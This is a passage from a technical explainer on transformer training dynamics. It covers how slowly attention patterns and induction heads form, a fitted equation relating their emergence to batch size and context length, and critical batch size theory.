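Gopalani and Hu mostly used linear attention, which omits the exponential softmax function, to rule that function out as the cause of the stall. The stall still occurred, and it was longer with standard softmax attention. They leave open why models learn attention patterns so slowly. The difficulty also varies by task, since the stall was very brief when models learned to copy or reverse a whole sequence.

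### One rule at a time

Researchers can vary the difficulty of the attention pattern in a second pair of artificial tasks. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a one-layer transformer a row of 16 random bits and trained it to predict a second row of 16. Each bit in the second row was 1 if an odd number of three particular bits in the first row were 1, and 0 otherwise. The three bits differed between outputs but stayed the same throughout a run.

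This rule, called parity, is an especially clear example of a task whose parts are useless alone. A model that has found two of the three relevant bits still has a 50% chance of being wrong, because the third can always reverse the answer.

The average loss fell in steps, with long plateaus between them. When Baherwani and colleagues separated the loss by output bit, they found that at each step the model learned the rule for one output. In the step they examined most closely, between updates 2,500 and 3,000, two attention heads shifted from nearly even attention to focusing on the bits needed for that output. With other random seeds, the model learned the 16 rules in a different order and at different times.

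With only 16 outputs, the individual steps still show in the average loss, whereas an average over thousands of skills could hide them.

Baherwani and colleagues then changed the number of relevant bits. With rows of 16 bits, the hardest rules used about half of them. One likely reason is that there are 12,870 ways to choose eight bits out of 16, but only 560 ways to choose three. With eight relevant bits, the model had made almost no progress after 10,000 updates, but it learned the same rule in under 1,000 when they raised the attention scores of the correct positions. With rows of 32 bits, the model could learn almost nothing except rules that used a single bit or all of them.

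### When longer sequences turn gradual learning abrupt

The second task used cellular automata, which generate coloured cells row by row. A lookup table sets each new cell's colour based only on the three nearest cells in the row above. Baherwani and colleagues used four colours, 16 rows per sequence and 256 possible tables. A four-layer model had to infer the table from the earlier rows and then apply it.

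With short rows, the loss fell smoothly. As the rows grew longer, a plateau appeared and lengthened, and the drop after it became more abrupt. With 512 cells per row, the model made no progress in 10,000 updates. The rule was equally simple at every length and depended on only three neighbouring cells, but in longer rows the model had to find those cells among more positions.

Raising the attention scores of the correct cells cut the plateau to about 100 updates, whatever the row length. The number of tables and colours made little difference to the plateau, except where the task became too hard to learn.

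Baherwani and colleagues kept the number of tokens per batch fixed, so lengthening the rows raised the context length C and lowered the batch size B, the number of sequences in each update. The plateau therefore can't be attributed to context length alone, although the effect of correcting the attention shows that the difficulty was in finding the right cells.

Adding more rows had a less regular effect. With very few rows, the model lacked the evidence to identify the table, so adding some shortened the plateau. Beyond a certain point, adding more lengthened it again. Similarly, Muşat and colleagues prove that, in a minimal model, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

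### Moving attention patterns between checkpoints

Baherwani and colleagues also tested models trained on ordinary text, using Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. They looked for the first public checkpoint at which a model's top prediction for a given prompt was correct. One prompt repeated a string of characters and stopped just before the final character. Others tested whether the model could complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, or name the recipient in a sentence where John gives something to Mary. The first correct checkpoint varied between seeds and was earlier on average in larger models.

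The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. To find out what had changed, the researchers ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded where each head attended. They then ran it through the earlier checkpoint, replacing one head's attention pattern at a time with the one recorded from the later checkpoint. They left all of the earlier checkpoint's weights unchanged, including those that determine what content a head passes on.

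They ranked the heads by how much each replacement raised the probability of the correct token, excluding heads that had only begun to attend more to the first token of the prompt. Replacing the attention patterns of the top 16 heads together recovered most of the later checkpoint's ability, and replacing fewer recovered less. For the repeated string, the important heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the token to copy. The model needed both.

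The earlier checkpoint could therefore use the right information once its heads attended to the right positions. This fits the results from the artificial tasks, but the method favours a positive result in two ways. The researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they used for the final test. The borrowed patterns also came from a model that had solved the prompt, so they indicated where the answer was, and finding the answer's location is most of a copying task.

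Some of the same heads were chosen for different copying prompts, which is somewhat reassuring. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of 16 heads chosen for different prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% by chance. But the overlap varied widely, and in one of the seven runs it was only 7%.

### From artificial tasks to natural text

Moving attention patterns into the earlier checkpoint shows what it lacked, but not why those patterns formed when they did. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about removing a head from a finished model. If the ability disappears, the model now needs that head, but this doesn't show that the head's formation created the ability. Showing that requires an experiment that changes training.

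For induction heads and natural text, the best such experiment is still the one by Olsson and colleagues, who altered the architecture to build in the previous-token step. In-context learning then improved earlier. In the toy model, building in this step amounts to supplying one of the three factors, which would explain the earlier improvement. Olsson and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions about large models from this experiment.

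In natural text, unlike in the artificial tasks, a previous-token head can be useful before any induction head exists, because the last two words together predict the next one better than the last word alone. This may be why Howe found previous-token attention well developed in Pythia before the induction score jumped. In Muşat and colleagues' minimal model, where previous-token attention has no other use, it is the last of the three parts to emerge. If one part develops early because it is useful on its own, it doesn't hold back the others, and the stall could be much shorter than if all three started equally weak.

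The attention patterns also differ. In the tasks of Gopalani and Hu and of Baherwani and colleagues, the correct positions are fixed in advance, so a head can learn them as places in the sequence. An induction head must find a position by its content, and that position changes with every text. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that content-dependent patterns may behave differently. Gopalani and Hu confirmed the repetitive outputs and near-parallel vectors early in the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo, but they did not intervene on attention in those models.

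A more direct test would clamp matching or copying throughout pretraining on ordinary text. Singh and colleagues could define the correct activations because every example in their task had one correct position to attend to. The correct activations are harder to define for ordinary text, which seldom has one such position, and where an earlier occurrence of a word is often a poor guide to what comes next.

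## What equation links induction heads to batch size and context length?

To follow up the batch-size effect that Aoyama and Wilcox had noticed, Aoyama and colleagues varied both batch size and context length. They fitted an equation to the results and presented it at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference:

U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

Here B is the batch size, C is the context length, U is the number of updates at which induction heads emerge, and T is a constant of about 575,000. Increasing B or C makes induction heads emerge after fewer updates.

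### The training runs

Most of the runs used a very small GPT-2 with 50 million parameters, two layers and eight attention heads per layer. Each model trained on one billion tokens of English web text from CC100, a cleaned-up sample of the Common Crawl archive. The peak learning rate, which scales how far the weights move at each update, was 0.0005 for every batch size.

Aoyama and colleagues trained two series of these small models. In the first, they repeatedly doubled the batch size from 4 to 512 and kept the context length at 1,024. In the second, they repeatedly doubled the context length from 4 to 2,048 and kept the batch size at 16. They varied only one setting at a time because training every combination would have taken 80 runs, which they considered too expensive.

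The emergence point of each run is again the first knot of the three-part line fitted to its prefix-matching scores.

The equation rests on more models than these. Aoyama and colleagues added seven runs of a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 with 12 layers and seven of a 350-million-parameter one with 24 layers. They also dated the transition in six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. With 18 small runs, this makes 38 models. Three of them never formed induction heads, which leaves 35 data points. (Both series include a batch size of 16 with a context length of 1,024, so the 18 small runs appear to cover 17 distinct settings.)

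### Shifting and slanting

Changing the settings can alter the learning curve in two ways, which Aoyama and colleagues call shifting and slanting. Shifting moves the first knot, the update at which the rise begins. Slanting changes the slope of the line after that knot, making the rise steeper or flatter.

They measured both with a rank correlation, ρ, which compares how the runs rank on two variables. It is 1 if the runs fall in the same order on both variables and −1 if the order is reversed.

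| What increased | Emergence point, in updates | Slope of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | Earlier at every step (ρ = −1.0) | No clear effect (ρ = 0.29, p = 0.49) |
| Context length | Earlier at every step (ρ = −1.0) | Steeper at every step (ρ = 1.0) |
| Share of sequences with a repeated pair | No significant effect (ρ = −0.64, p = 0.12) | Steeper (ρ = 0.93, p = 0.002) |

A larger batch therefore only shifts the curve, while a longer context also changes its slope. Models trained with larger batches also had weaker induction heads at the end of training. This may be due more to the fixed amount of training text than to batch size itself. With a batch size of 512, the model had only about 1,100 updates left after the emergence point, compared with almost 58,000 for a batch size of 16.

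With context lengths of 4, 8 and 16, the scores never rose above chance, and no induction heads formed. Induction heads only improve predictions when a pair of adjacent tokens recurs, and more than 95% of sequences of these lengths contained no such repeat, so the models had almost nothing to learn from. At a context length of 32, the heads were very weak at best, but Aoyama and colleagues kept that setting in the fit.

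The last row of the table comes from a separate test. A longer context puts more tokens into each update and also gives pairs more room to recur. To separate these effects, Aoyama and colleagues held batch size and context length constant and changed the text. They cut the corpus into short sequences and selected them so that between 30% and 100% contained at least one repeated pair. They used natural sequences because inserting or deleting pairs would have broken the grammar.

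At 30%, no induction heads formed. Above that, more repetition made the rise steeper and the final heads stronger but didn't significantly change when the rise began. Aoyama and colleagues conclude that the number of tokens per update causes the shifting, while the rate at which repeated pairs appear during training causes the slanting.

The evidence on slanting is good, but the absence of shifting is less certain. The correlation of −0.64 would be a sizeable effect if it were real, with emergence coming earlier when there is more repetition, but seven runs are too few to distinguish it from chance.

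### From curves to an equation

In both series, the emergence point moved in the same direction at every step. To turn this into a forecast, Aoyama and colleagues assumed a power law, in which multiplying a setting by some factor always multiplies the result by another fixed factor:

U = e^α × B^β × C^γ.

The exponents β and γ say how strongly each setting matters, and e^α sets the overall scale. Taking natural logarithms of both sides turns the products into sums:

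ln U = α + β ln B + γ ln C.

This is the equation of a flat surface, so ordinary linear regression can find the three unknowns by minimizing the sum of the squared differences between predicted and observed ln U. Because a difference between logarithms corresponds to a ratio, predicting 1,000 updates when 2,000 were observed counts as the same size of error as predicting 10,000 when 20,000 were observed. Kaplan and colleagues used the same approach in 2020 for their scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and training data.

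The first regression also included the number of parameters, but Aoyama and colleagues dropped it because its coefficient was close to zero. The remaining three coefficients were as follows.

| Coefficient | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| α (overall scale) | 13.263 | 12.382 to 14.144 |
| β (batch size) | −0.369 | −0.452 to −0.286 |
| γ (context length) | −0.616 | −0.760 to −0.471 |

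Writing T for e^α and moving the negative exponents into the denominator gives the equation at the start of the section. For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, B^0.3689 is 2.78 and C^0.6155 is 71.3. Dividing 575,500 by their product, about 198, gives about 2,900 updates. The extra decimals are worth keeping because the rounded exponents 0.37 and 0.62 would give 2,800.

T is the number of updates the equation gives when B and C are both 1, but this value has no practical meaning because an induction head can't form in a sequence of one token. T is also poorly determined, since the interval for α corresponds to anything from 240,000 to 1.4 million updates. Predictions within the range of the data are much less uncertain, because a higher α goes with steeper exponents and their effects largely cancel.

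Aoyama and colleagues read the equation in another way by moving everything except T to one side:

U × B^0.37 × C^0.62 = T.

They call the left-hand side the number of token-weighted updates. Each update counts for more if it covers more text. When training time is measured this way, induction heads begin to form at roughly the same point, T, in all the runs, whatever their settings.

*Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025), an earlier version of the work, used a simpler formula that gave batch size and context length each an exponent of one half, so that only their product mattered. The formula is printed as U = T√(BC), which would make emergence later with larger batches and contradict the paper's own curves. It makes sense if the left-hand side is the number of tokens, N, since U = T/√(BC) implies N = T√(BC).

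### Why larger batches mean fewer updates but more tokens

The number of tokens read by the emergence point follows from the identity N = U × B × C:

N = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62) × B × C = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

The exponents have changed sign. With a larger batch or a longer context, induction heads emerge after fewer updates but more tokens.

Under this equation, doubling the batch size multiplies the number of updates needed by 2^−0.37, or about 0.77, a 23% reduction. But each update processes twice as much text, so the total number of tokens rises by about 55% (2 × 2^−0.37 ≈ 1.55).

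| Change | Updates needed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Double the batch size | × 0.77 | × 1.55 |
| Double the context length | × 0.65 | × 1.31 |

Both fitted exponents in the formula for U lie between 0 and −1. If both were 0, induction heads would always appear after the same number of updates, regardless of how much text each update used, and if both were −1, they would always appear after the same number of tokens. Averaging each update over twice as much text therefore reduces the number of updates needed, but by less than half.

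The amount of text processed does not by itself explain the shifting effect. At any given update, a model trained with large batches has processed more text than one trained with small batches. If that were the only cause of its lead, the curves would coincide when the scores were plotted against tokens. When Aoyama and colleagues plotted them this way, the order of the curves reversed, and the models with the smallest batches and shortest contexts came first. Induction heads therefore don't emerge after a fixed number of either updates or tokens.

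The runs that Aoyama and colleagues repeated with several seeds show, without any fitted curve, that induction heads form after fewer updates but more tokens when the batch or context is larger. At a context length of 1,024, increasing the batch size 32-fold, from 16 to 512, reduced the number of updates needed from about 3,200 to 810 but increased the number of tokens from 53 million to 426 million. At a batch size of 16, increasing the context length 32-fold, from 64 to 2,048, reduced the updates from 20,300 to 2,900 but increased the tokens from 21 million to 94 million.

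Lengthening the context saved more updates than enlarging the batch, although both multiplied the text per update by 32. This is why the exponent for context length is larger. The timing of induction heads evidently depends on how the tokens are divided into sequences, as well as on the number of tokens per update. Sixteen sequences of 2,048 tokens and 512 sequences of 64 tokens both contain 32,768 tokens, but the equation gives 1,900 updates for the first setting and about 4,500 for the second, which Aoyama and colleagues did not train.

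### Six settings, predicted and observed

Aoyama and colleagues trained six of the 50-million-parameter settings with two more random seeds. They report each setting's average emergence point over its three runs, but not the point the equation predicts. The predictions below were calculated from the equation using the published coefficients, to four decimals. The emergence points were averaged as logarithms, then converted back into numbers of updates. The last column shows the standard deviation between seeds as a percentage.

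| (B, C) | Predicted updates | Observed updates | Prediction is | Spread between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (16, 64) | 16,000 | 20,300 | 21% too early | 15% |
| (16, 256) | 6,800 | 6,700 | 1% too late | 16% |
| (16, 1,024) | 2,900 | 3,200 | 10% too early | 7% |
| (16, 2,048) | 1,900 | 2,900 | 34% too early | 2% |
| (128, 1,024) | 1,350 | 970 | 39% too late | 5% |
| (512, 1,024) | 810 | 810 | less than 1% off | 8% |

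The observed values fall by a factor of 25 from the first row to the last, and the equation predicts each to within 40%. That is accurate enough to help an engineer decide where to place checkpoints. But it doesn't test the equation on new settings, because the fit included one seed from each setting.

Repeated runs of a setting mostly agreed to within 16%, so chance differences between seeds can't explain the two largest errors. Checkpoint spacing may explain part of one of them. With batches of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the checkpoints at 100 and 200 million tokens fall at updates 763 and 1,526. The predicted 1,350 and the observed 970 both lie between these checkpoints, where nobody measured the score, so the position of the knot depends on how the lines fit.

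The same explanation does not work for a batch size of 16 and a context length of 2,048. The equation predicts emergence at 62 million tokens, but in the runs it occurred at 94 million. There are checkpoints between the two at 70, 80 and 90 million tokens, which is enough to show that the prediction was too early. Lengthening the context from 1,024 to 2,048 reduced the number of updates needed by only about a tenth in the runs, while the equation predicts a 35% reduction for every doubling.

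The observed emergence points range from about 21 million tokens at (16, 64), which is 2% of the way through the billion-token run, to 426 million at (512, 1,024), which is 43%. After 100 million tokens, the first model would have induction heads and the second would not.

### How closely the equation fits

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens across the 35 models. The fit covers settings from about 500 to 2 million tokens per update, a factor of roughly 4,000. That is between three and four orders of magnitude, not the five stated in the paper. The correlation somewhat overstates the equation's accuracy because both token counts contain the known factor B × C.

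Cross-validation is a stricter check. Aoyama and colleagues divided the 35 models into five groups of seven, fitted the equation to four of the groups and used it to predict the fifth, until each group had been the one left out. They scored the predictions with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean).

Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the group's average for every model scores 0. The five groups scored 0.77, 0.90, 0.93, 0.83 and 0.82, which is a good result for an equation with two inputs. The exponents were also fairly stable, ranging from −0.35 to −0.40 for batch size and from −0.54 to −0.65 for context length. The models left out were of the same kinds as those in the fit, so these scores don't measure how well the equation extends to other training set-ups.

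Aoyama and colleagues also fitted the equation separately for each of the three seeds, using only the six settings in the table above. On average, R² was 0.97, the exponent for context length was −0.59 and the exponent for batch size was −0.47. The batch size exponent lies just outside the confidence interval from the 35 models. The estimated effect of batch size therefore depends noticeably on which runs are included, even though the equation fits well in both analyses.

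The coefficients also depend on how one measures the ability. Aoyama and colleagues repeated the procedure with logit attribution, which measures a head's effect on the output, and with the two measures of associative recall, which test whether the whole model predicts the right token. The last column gives each equation's result for a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024.

| Measure | α | β | γ | R² on models left out | Updates at (16, 1,024) |
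|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix-matching score | 13.26 | −0.37 | −0.62 | 0.77 to 0.93 | 2,900 |
| Logit attribution | 13.59 | −0.38 | −0.65 | 0.76 to 0.91 | 3,200 |
| Recall, mean rank | 12.71 | −0.49 | −0.47 | 0.59 to 0.89 | 3,400 |
| Recall, accuracy | 16.28 | −0.59 | −0.80 | 0.79 to 0.94 | 9,200 |

The two measures of single heads give almost the same equation. Accuracy, which counts only cases where the model ranks the correct token first, gives a much later point in training. The gap is smaller at some settings. With a batch size of 512 and the same context length, the accuracy equation gives about 1,200 updates, compared with 810 for prefix matching. The accuracy equation is better for predicting when a model will get copying tasks right, and the first equation is better for predicting when the mechanism starts to form.

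In all four equations, the exponents for batch size and context length are negative and statistically significant, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its exact size.

### Earlier emergence and the final loss

Induction heads form after fewer updates when batches are larger. To check whether larger batches also produce a better model, Aoyama and colleagues compared the point at which induction heads emerged in each run with the run's final validation loss, the loss on text kept out of training.

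A model with a long context would normally have an advantage in such a comparison because it can use more of the earlier text to make each prediction. To remove this advantage, they gave every model the validation text in pieces of 64 tokens, so that all models had the same information for each prediction. As a result, the test doesn't measure anything a model has learned about using text further back.

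At a context length of 1,024, increasing the batch size from 4 to 64 made the emergence point earlier and lowered the final loss. Beyond 64, the loss rose again. The losses form a V when plotted against the emergence point, with the best models in the middle. A second series, with a batch size of 128 and context lengths from 64 to 4,096, also produced a V.

When the amount of text is fixed, choosing a batch size involves a trade-off between the number of updates and the accuracy of each one. With one billion tokens and a context length of 1,024, the best batch size was 64, which allowed about 15,000 updates. Larger batches make the direction of each update less noisy, but past a certain point, doubling the batch size hardly improves the direction and still halves the number of updates. Aoyama and colleagues connect this to the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches save few further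 updates.

They suggest that forecasting when induction heads emerge could help engineers choose settings, since earlier emergence is beneficial only up to a point. But the V doesn't show that the timing of induction heads affects the final loss. Batch size determines both how soon the heads form and how many updates the model gets, and the number of updates alone could produce the V. The best batch size also depends on the budget. With ten billion tokens instead of one billion, a batch size of 512 would allow 19,000 updates, more than the best model in the first series had, so the lowest loss would probably occur at a larger batch size and an earlier emergence point.

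## Where do the effects of batch size and context length level off or reverse?

In the fitted equation, each doubling of the batch size reduces the number of updates needed for induction heads to form by 23%, however large the batch already is. That would mean a large enough batch could produce them after a single update. This can't happen, because each update moves the weights only a short way, so the reduction must shrink at some point. Theory predicts this for batch size, and the runs by Aoyama and colleagues show signs of it for both batch size and context length. With very long contexts, the effect may reverse.

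### Gradient noise

The gradient is the direction in weight space along which the loss changes fastest. Each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the training text. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, by McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei of OpenAI (2018), provides the standard account of how this noise limits the value of large batches.

Averaging the gradients of B independent sequences divides the variance of the noise by B. As an invented example, suppose the true gradient has length 1 and the gradient from a single sequence is typically off by 10. With 4 sequences, the typical error is 5, so the update is mostly noise. With 100 sequences, the error is 1, as large as the true gradient. With 10,000, it is 0.1, and doubling the batch again would barely improve the direction of the update.

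The noise scale is the batch size at which noise and gradient are equally large, which is 100 in this example. In its simplest form,

B_noise = (total variance of single-sequence gradients) / (squared length of the true gradient).

McCandlish and colleagues then work out how much one update can lower the loss. They approximate the loss near the current weights by a quadratic and choose the best step size for each batch size. The result is

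progress per update = (greatest possible progress) / (1 + B_noise / B).

Doubling the batch size almost doubles the progress per training step when the batch size is far below the noise scale, but adds little when it is far above, because progress per step is already close to the maximum.

### The critical batch size

Averaging this result over a whole run gives the number of updates needed to reach a chosen level of performance:

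U = U_min × (1 + B_crit / B).

U_min is the number of updates that training would need with an unlimited batch size, and B_crit is the critical batch size. McCandlish and colleagues find B_crit by fitting the curve to training runs. Their theory predicts that B_crit roughly equals the noise scale, averaged over the run. Across eight tasks, including image recognition and the video game Dota 2, the prediction was right to within an order of magnitude.

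Multiplying both sides by B gives the number of sequences training requires, U_min × (B + B_crit), so larger batches always need more text. At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum amount of text.

On logarithmic axes, the slope of the curve is −B_crit / (B + B_crit). It can be compared directly with the exponent of −0.37 in the fitted equation, except that it changes with B. Doubling the batch halves the number of updates when the slope is −1 and leaves it unchanged when the slope is 0.

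| Batch size | Updates (minimum = 1) | Text read (minimum = 1) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| B_crit / 8 | 9 | 1.1 | −0.89 |
| B_crit / 2 | 3 | 1.5 | −0.67 |
| B_crit | 2 | 2 | −0.50 |
| 2 × B_crit | 1.5 | 3 | −0.33 |
| 8 × B_crit | 1.1 | 9 | −0.11 |

The slope equals −0.37 at only one point, where B is 1.7 times B_crit. If induction heads follow this curve, the fitted exponent is an average of the slope over a bend, and smaller or larger batches would have given a different exponent. The bend is gradual. *LIBRA* (2026), which presents a system for adjusting batch size during training, describes the critical batch size as a transition between saving time and saving text rather than a hard limit.

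### A moving target

The critical batch size changes during training. McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale rises as the loss falls. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) directly measured the change in critical batch size in two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

They took a saved checkpoint and continued training from it several times, each time with a different batch size. They scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size and trained each run on 2 billion tokens. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose final loss was at most 0.01 higher than that of any smaller batch. This is stricter than the 2018 definition, under which training at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum amount of text.

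The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each. The smallest batch tested from the start held 64 documents, so the early values were near zero only relative to 4,096. The two models had similar curves. The noise scale was a poor substitute for measuring the critical batch size, because it was too low by several orders of magnitude. Merrill and colleagues point out that its derivation assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction and that training uses plain gradient descent, whereas language models usually train with Adam.

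They then used their measurements to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 608 billion tokens. The batch size started at 1,024 documents and doubled at 168 billion and again at 503 billion tokens. This run took 43% fewer updates than one that kept the batch at 1,024, and it reached a slightly lower loss (2.589 compared with 2.606). A run that used 4,096 documents from the beginning took 75% fewer updates and reached 2.596. After further training with a falling learning rate, the 4,096-document run had the highest loss of the three.

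Induction heads form early, when the critical batch size is still small, so a batch size that suits most of a run may be well above the critical size when they form. Developers of large models often increase the batch size during training. According to *LIBRA*, Llama 3's batches grew from 4 million to 16 million tokens, and DeepSeek-V3's grew from 3,072 to 15,360 sequences over 469 billion tokens. A forecast for such a run should use the starting batch size. Even Llama 3's starting batch size is about twice the largest in Aoyama and colleagues' data.

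### Does the 2018 formula still hold?

The formula fits the early part of training better than the rest. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained models with 122 million to 1 billion parameters at a constant learning rate. At first, smaller batches reached a given loss with less text, consistent with the formula, but later in training larger batches did. Induction heads form early, so they probably form while the formula still works.

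Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, raises a related objection. If larger batches always need more text, the best batch size for a fixed amount of text is one. In practice, the best batch size with the usual optimiser is much larger and grows with the amount of text. Schaipp proposes a different formula for the final loss:

loss = E + A / P^a + G / M^b + H / K^c,

where P is the number of parameters, M the batch size in tokens and K the number of updates, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. With this formula, the best batch size grows roughly with the square root of the training text (the fitted exponent is 0.57). The number of updates needed to reach a target loss still levels off as batches grow. The levelling off hardly depends on model size, but it does depend on the amount of training text.

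The two formulas disagree about the best batch size but agree that increasing the batch size eventually stops reducing the number of updates needed. The implication that Schaipp criticises matches the observations for induction heads, which emerged after the fewest tokens in the runs with the smallest batches.

The critical batch size also depends on the measure used. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) fits the 2018 curve to several measures of models that predict users' next actions. The critical batch size was about 570 for the loss and for one measure of retrieval, but only about a third of that for measures of how high the right item ranks in a list. A value estimated from a language model's average loss may therefore be wrong for its induction heads.

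### Three batch sizes compared

The averages published by Aoyama and colleagues allow a rough test of the saturating curve, which they did not fit to their runs. At a context length of 1,024, they give three-seed averages for batch sizes of 16, 128 and 512. The slope is −0.58 between 16 and 128 and −0.13 between 128 and 512, whereas a power law would have the same slope in both intervals.

The two kinds of curve can be compared by drawing each through the first and last points and checking its value in the middle.

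| Batch size | Saturating curve | Power law | Observed updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,210 (fitted) | 3,210 (fitted) | 3,210 |
| 128 | 1,045 | 1,410 | 970 |
| 512 | 810 (fitted) | 810 (fitted) | 810 |

At the middle point, the saturating curve is 8% too high and the power law is 45% too high. The fitted saturating curve has a critical batch size of about 54 sequences and a minimum of about 735 updates. This agrees with Aoyama and colleagues, who observe from their plots that the emergence point changes little beyond a batch size of 128 and suspect that it becomes constant once the gradient estimate is good enough.

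However, three points are too few to determine the shape of the curve. Two of them fix the constants, leaving only one to test the fit, and many other bending curves would fit that point too. The middle point is the least certain, because the observed value and both predictions lie between the checkpoints at updates 763 and 1,526. If the rise began at update 1,410, the slope would be constant and the evidence for levelling off would disappear. The three seeds agree closely, but they share the same checkpoints, so they could all be wrong in the same direction.

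The 2018 derivation assumes the best learning rate for each batch size, and larger batches allow larger steps because their gradients are less noisy. Aoyama and colleagues used the same peak learning rate for every batch size, so their large-batch runs may have moved less at each update than they could have. That would make the curve level off at too small a batch size.

Their learning rate schedule could have the same effect, because the rate falls along a cosine curve over the run. Induction heads emerged 5% of the way through the run with a batch size of 16, when the learning rate was still near its peak, but 43% of the way through with a batch size of 512, when it had already dropped considerably. So the 735 updates may be a minimum for these training settings rather than for induction heads in general.

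The choice of curve matters most for large batches. For a batch size of 4,096 and a context length of 1,024, the fitted equation gives about 375 updates (1.6 billion tokens), while the saturating curve gives about 745 (3.1 billion tokens). An engineer who relied on the first forecast could conclude too early that the heads had failed to form.

### Longer contexts save less and less

Context length has a similar pattern. With the batch size fixed at 16, Aoyama and colleagues' averages give these slopes:

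| Context length | Observed updates | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 64 to 256 | 20,300 to 6,700 | −0.80 |
| 256 to 1,024 | 6,700 to 3,200 | −0.53 |
| 1,024 to 2,048 | 3,200 to 2,900 | −0.16 |

The equation's single exponent of −0.62 lies between the first two slopes. This explains why it predicts emergence too early at 2,048 tokens.

The evidence for levelling off is firmer for context length than for batch size, partly because there are four points instead of three. Each average could also lie anywhere between its neighbouring checkpoints, and the first slope would still be −0.71 or steeper and the last −0.41 or shallower. A saturating curve of the same form, with C in place of B, fits well when drawn through the first and last points. It gives 6,800 updates at 256 tokens and 3,400 at 1,024, both within 7% of the observed values. A power law through the same two points gives 9,300 and 4,200, which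 are more than 30% too high. But the theory of gradient noise was not designed for context length, so the saturating curve is only a description of the data.

Longer contexts and larger batches both put more tokens into each update, but the benefit of a longer context must have been limited by something other than the gradient estimate no longer improving with more tokens. In the runs with a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, doubling the context length reduced the number of updates before emergence by 11%. Increasing the batch size to 128 instead reduced it by about a third per doubling. Even if the emergence point at 128 were at the very end of its checkpoint gap, the reduction would be 22% per doubling, so more tokens per update could still improve the gradient considerably.

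One possibility is that the extra tokens in a longer context come from the same text as the tokens before them. McCandlish and colleagues' rule that noise variance falls in proportion to batch size holds only for independent examples. Another thousand tokens of the same article share its topic and vocabulary, so they probably reduce the noise less than a thousand tokens of a different article would. The other possibility is that a longer context makes the task harder.

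### Tasks in which longer contexts delay learning

Experiments on artificial tasks support the second possibility. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, trained small transformers on associative recall. Each sequence listed pairs of tokens, a key and its value, then repeated one of the keys. The model had to give the matching value, which transformers typically do by forming an induction head. A sequence with N_pairs pairs has 2 × N_pairs + 1 tokens.

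Accuracy stayed low for a long time and then rose abruptly. Zucchet and colleagues dated the change to the point at which accuracy reached 5% and found that

plateau length = 0.55 × V^0.79 × N_pairs^2.25,

where V is the number of different tokens in the task. The fit was close (R² = 0.98). Doubling the number of pairs made the plateau almost five times as long. In Aoyama and colleagues' equation, a longer context has the opposite effect.

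Zucchet and colleagues help explain the delay with a simpler model, a single attention layer that must find the one relevant token in a sequence of length L and learn how to transform it. At the start, attention is spread evenly, so the relevant token gets only 1/L of it and the weights that transform the token receive a weak training signal. Each part slows the other's learning, as in the three-factor toy model. The duration of the resulting plateau is roughly proportional to L.

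In a full transformer on a similar task, the plateau grew with L to the power 0.80. The exponent for associative recall is much higher, at 2.25. Zucchet and colleagues suspect this is because two attention layers must learn to focus at the same time, each adding to the exponent, but they did not test this. They warn that the exponents depend on the optimiser, the architecture and the details of the task, so 2.25 is not a general constant.

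Muşat and colleagues derived an exponent of exactly 2 for the minimal model mentioned earlier. Its context consists of N item–label pairs, followed by one of the items again, and the model must give that item's label. The proof relies on several simplifications:

- Only three weights can change, and all three start at zero.
- The vectors for items, labels and positions all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.
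- The repeated item always comes from the last pair.
- Training follows the gradient over the entire data distribution, in continuous time instead of separate updates.

The three weights correspond to the parts of an induction head. The first, α, makes each label attend to the item before it. The second, β, makes the repeated item attend to the label whose item matches. The third, γ, copies that label to the output. Muşat and colleagues count a weight as emerged when it reaches one half, and they prove that γ always emerges first, then β, then α. When the number of pairs, N, is large, γ emerges in time proportional to N, while β and α emerge in time proportional to N². The induction head needs all three weights, so doubling a large N makes it take about four times as long to form.

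The weights grow in this order because their training signals differ in strength. Before any attention pattern has formed, the second layer returns an average of everything in the context. The correct label makes up about 1/N of that average, which is enough for γ to start growing. β can only grow by using what the first layer retrieves, and an untrained first layer retrieves the right item with a strength of about 1/N. This multiplies the 1/N from the second layer, so the signal for β is about 1/N². Once β and γ have grown, α gets a strong signal and grows quickly.

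The three-weight model behaves much like a slightly more general version, in which Muşat and colleagues prove that training can change only 19 independent quantities. When they trained that version, the three that form the induction head grew much larger than the rest, and freezing the other 16 at zero made almost no difference to the loss curve.

The assumption about the gradient matters more for a comparison with pretraining. The theorem assumes that each update is based on the entire data distribution and so has no noise. It therefore describes how U_min in the 2018 formula grows with context length in this task, but its assumption rules out any benefit from putting more text into each update.

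### Why natural text gives the opposite result

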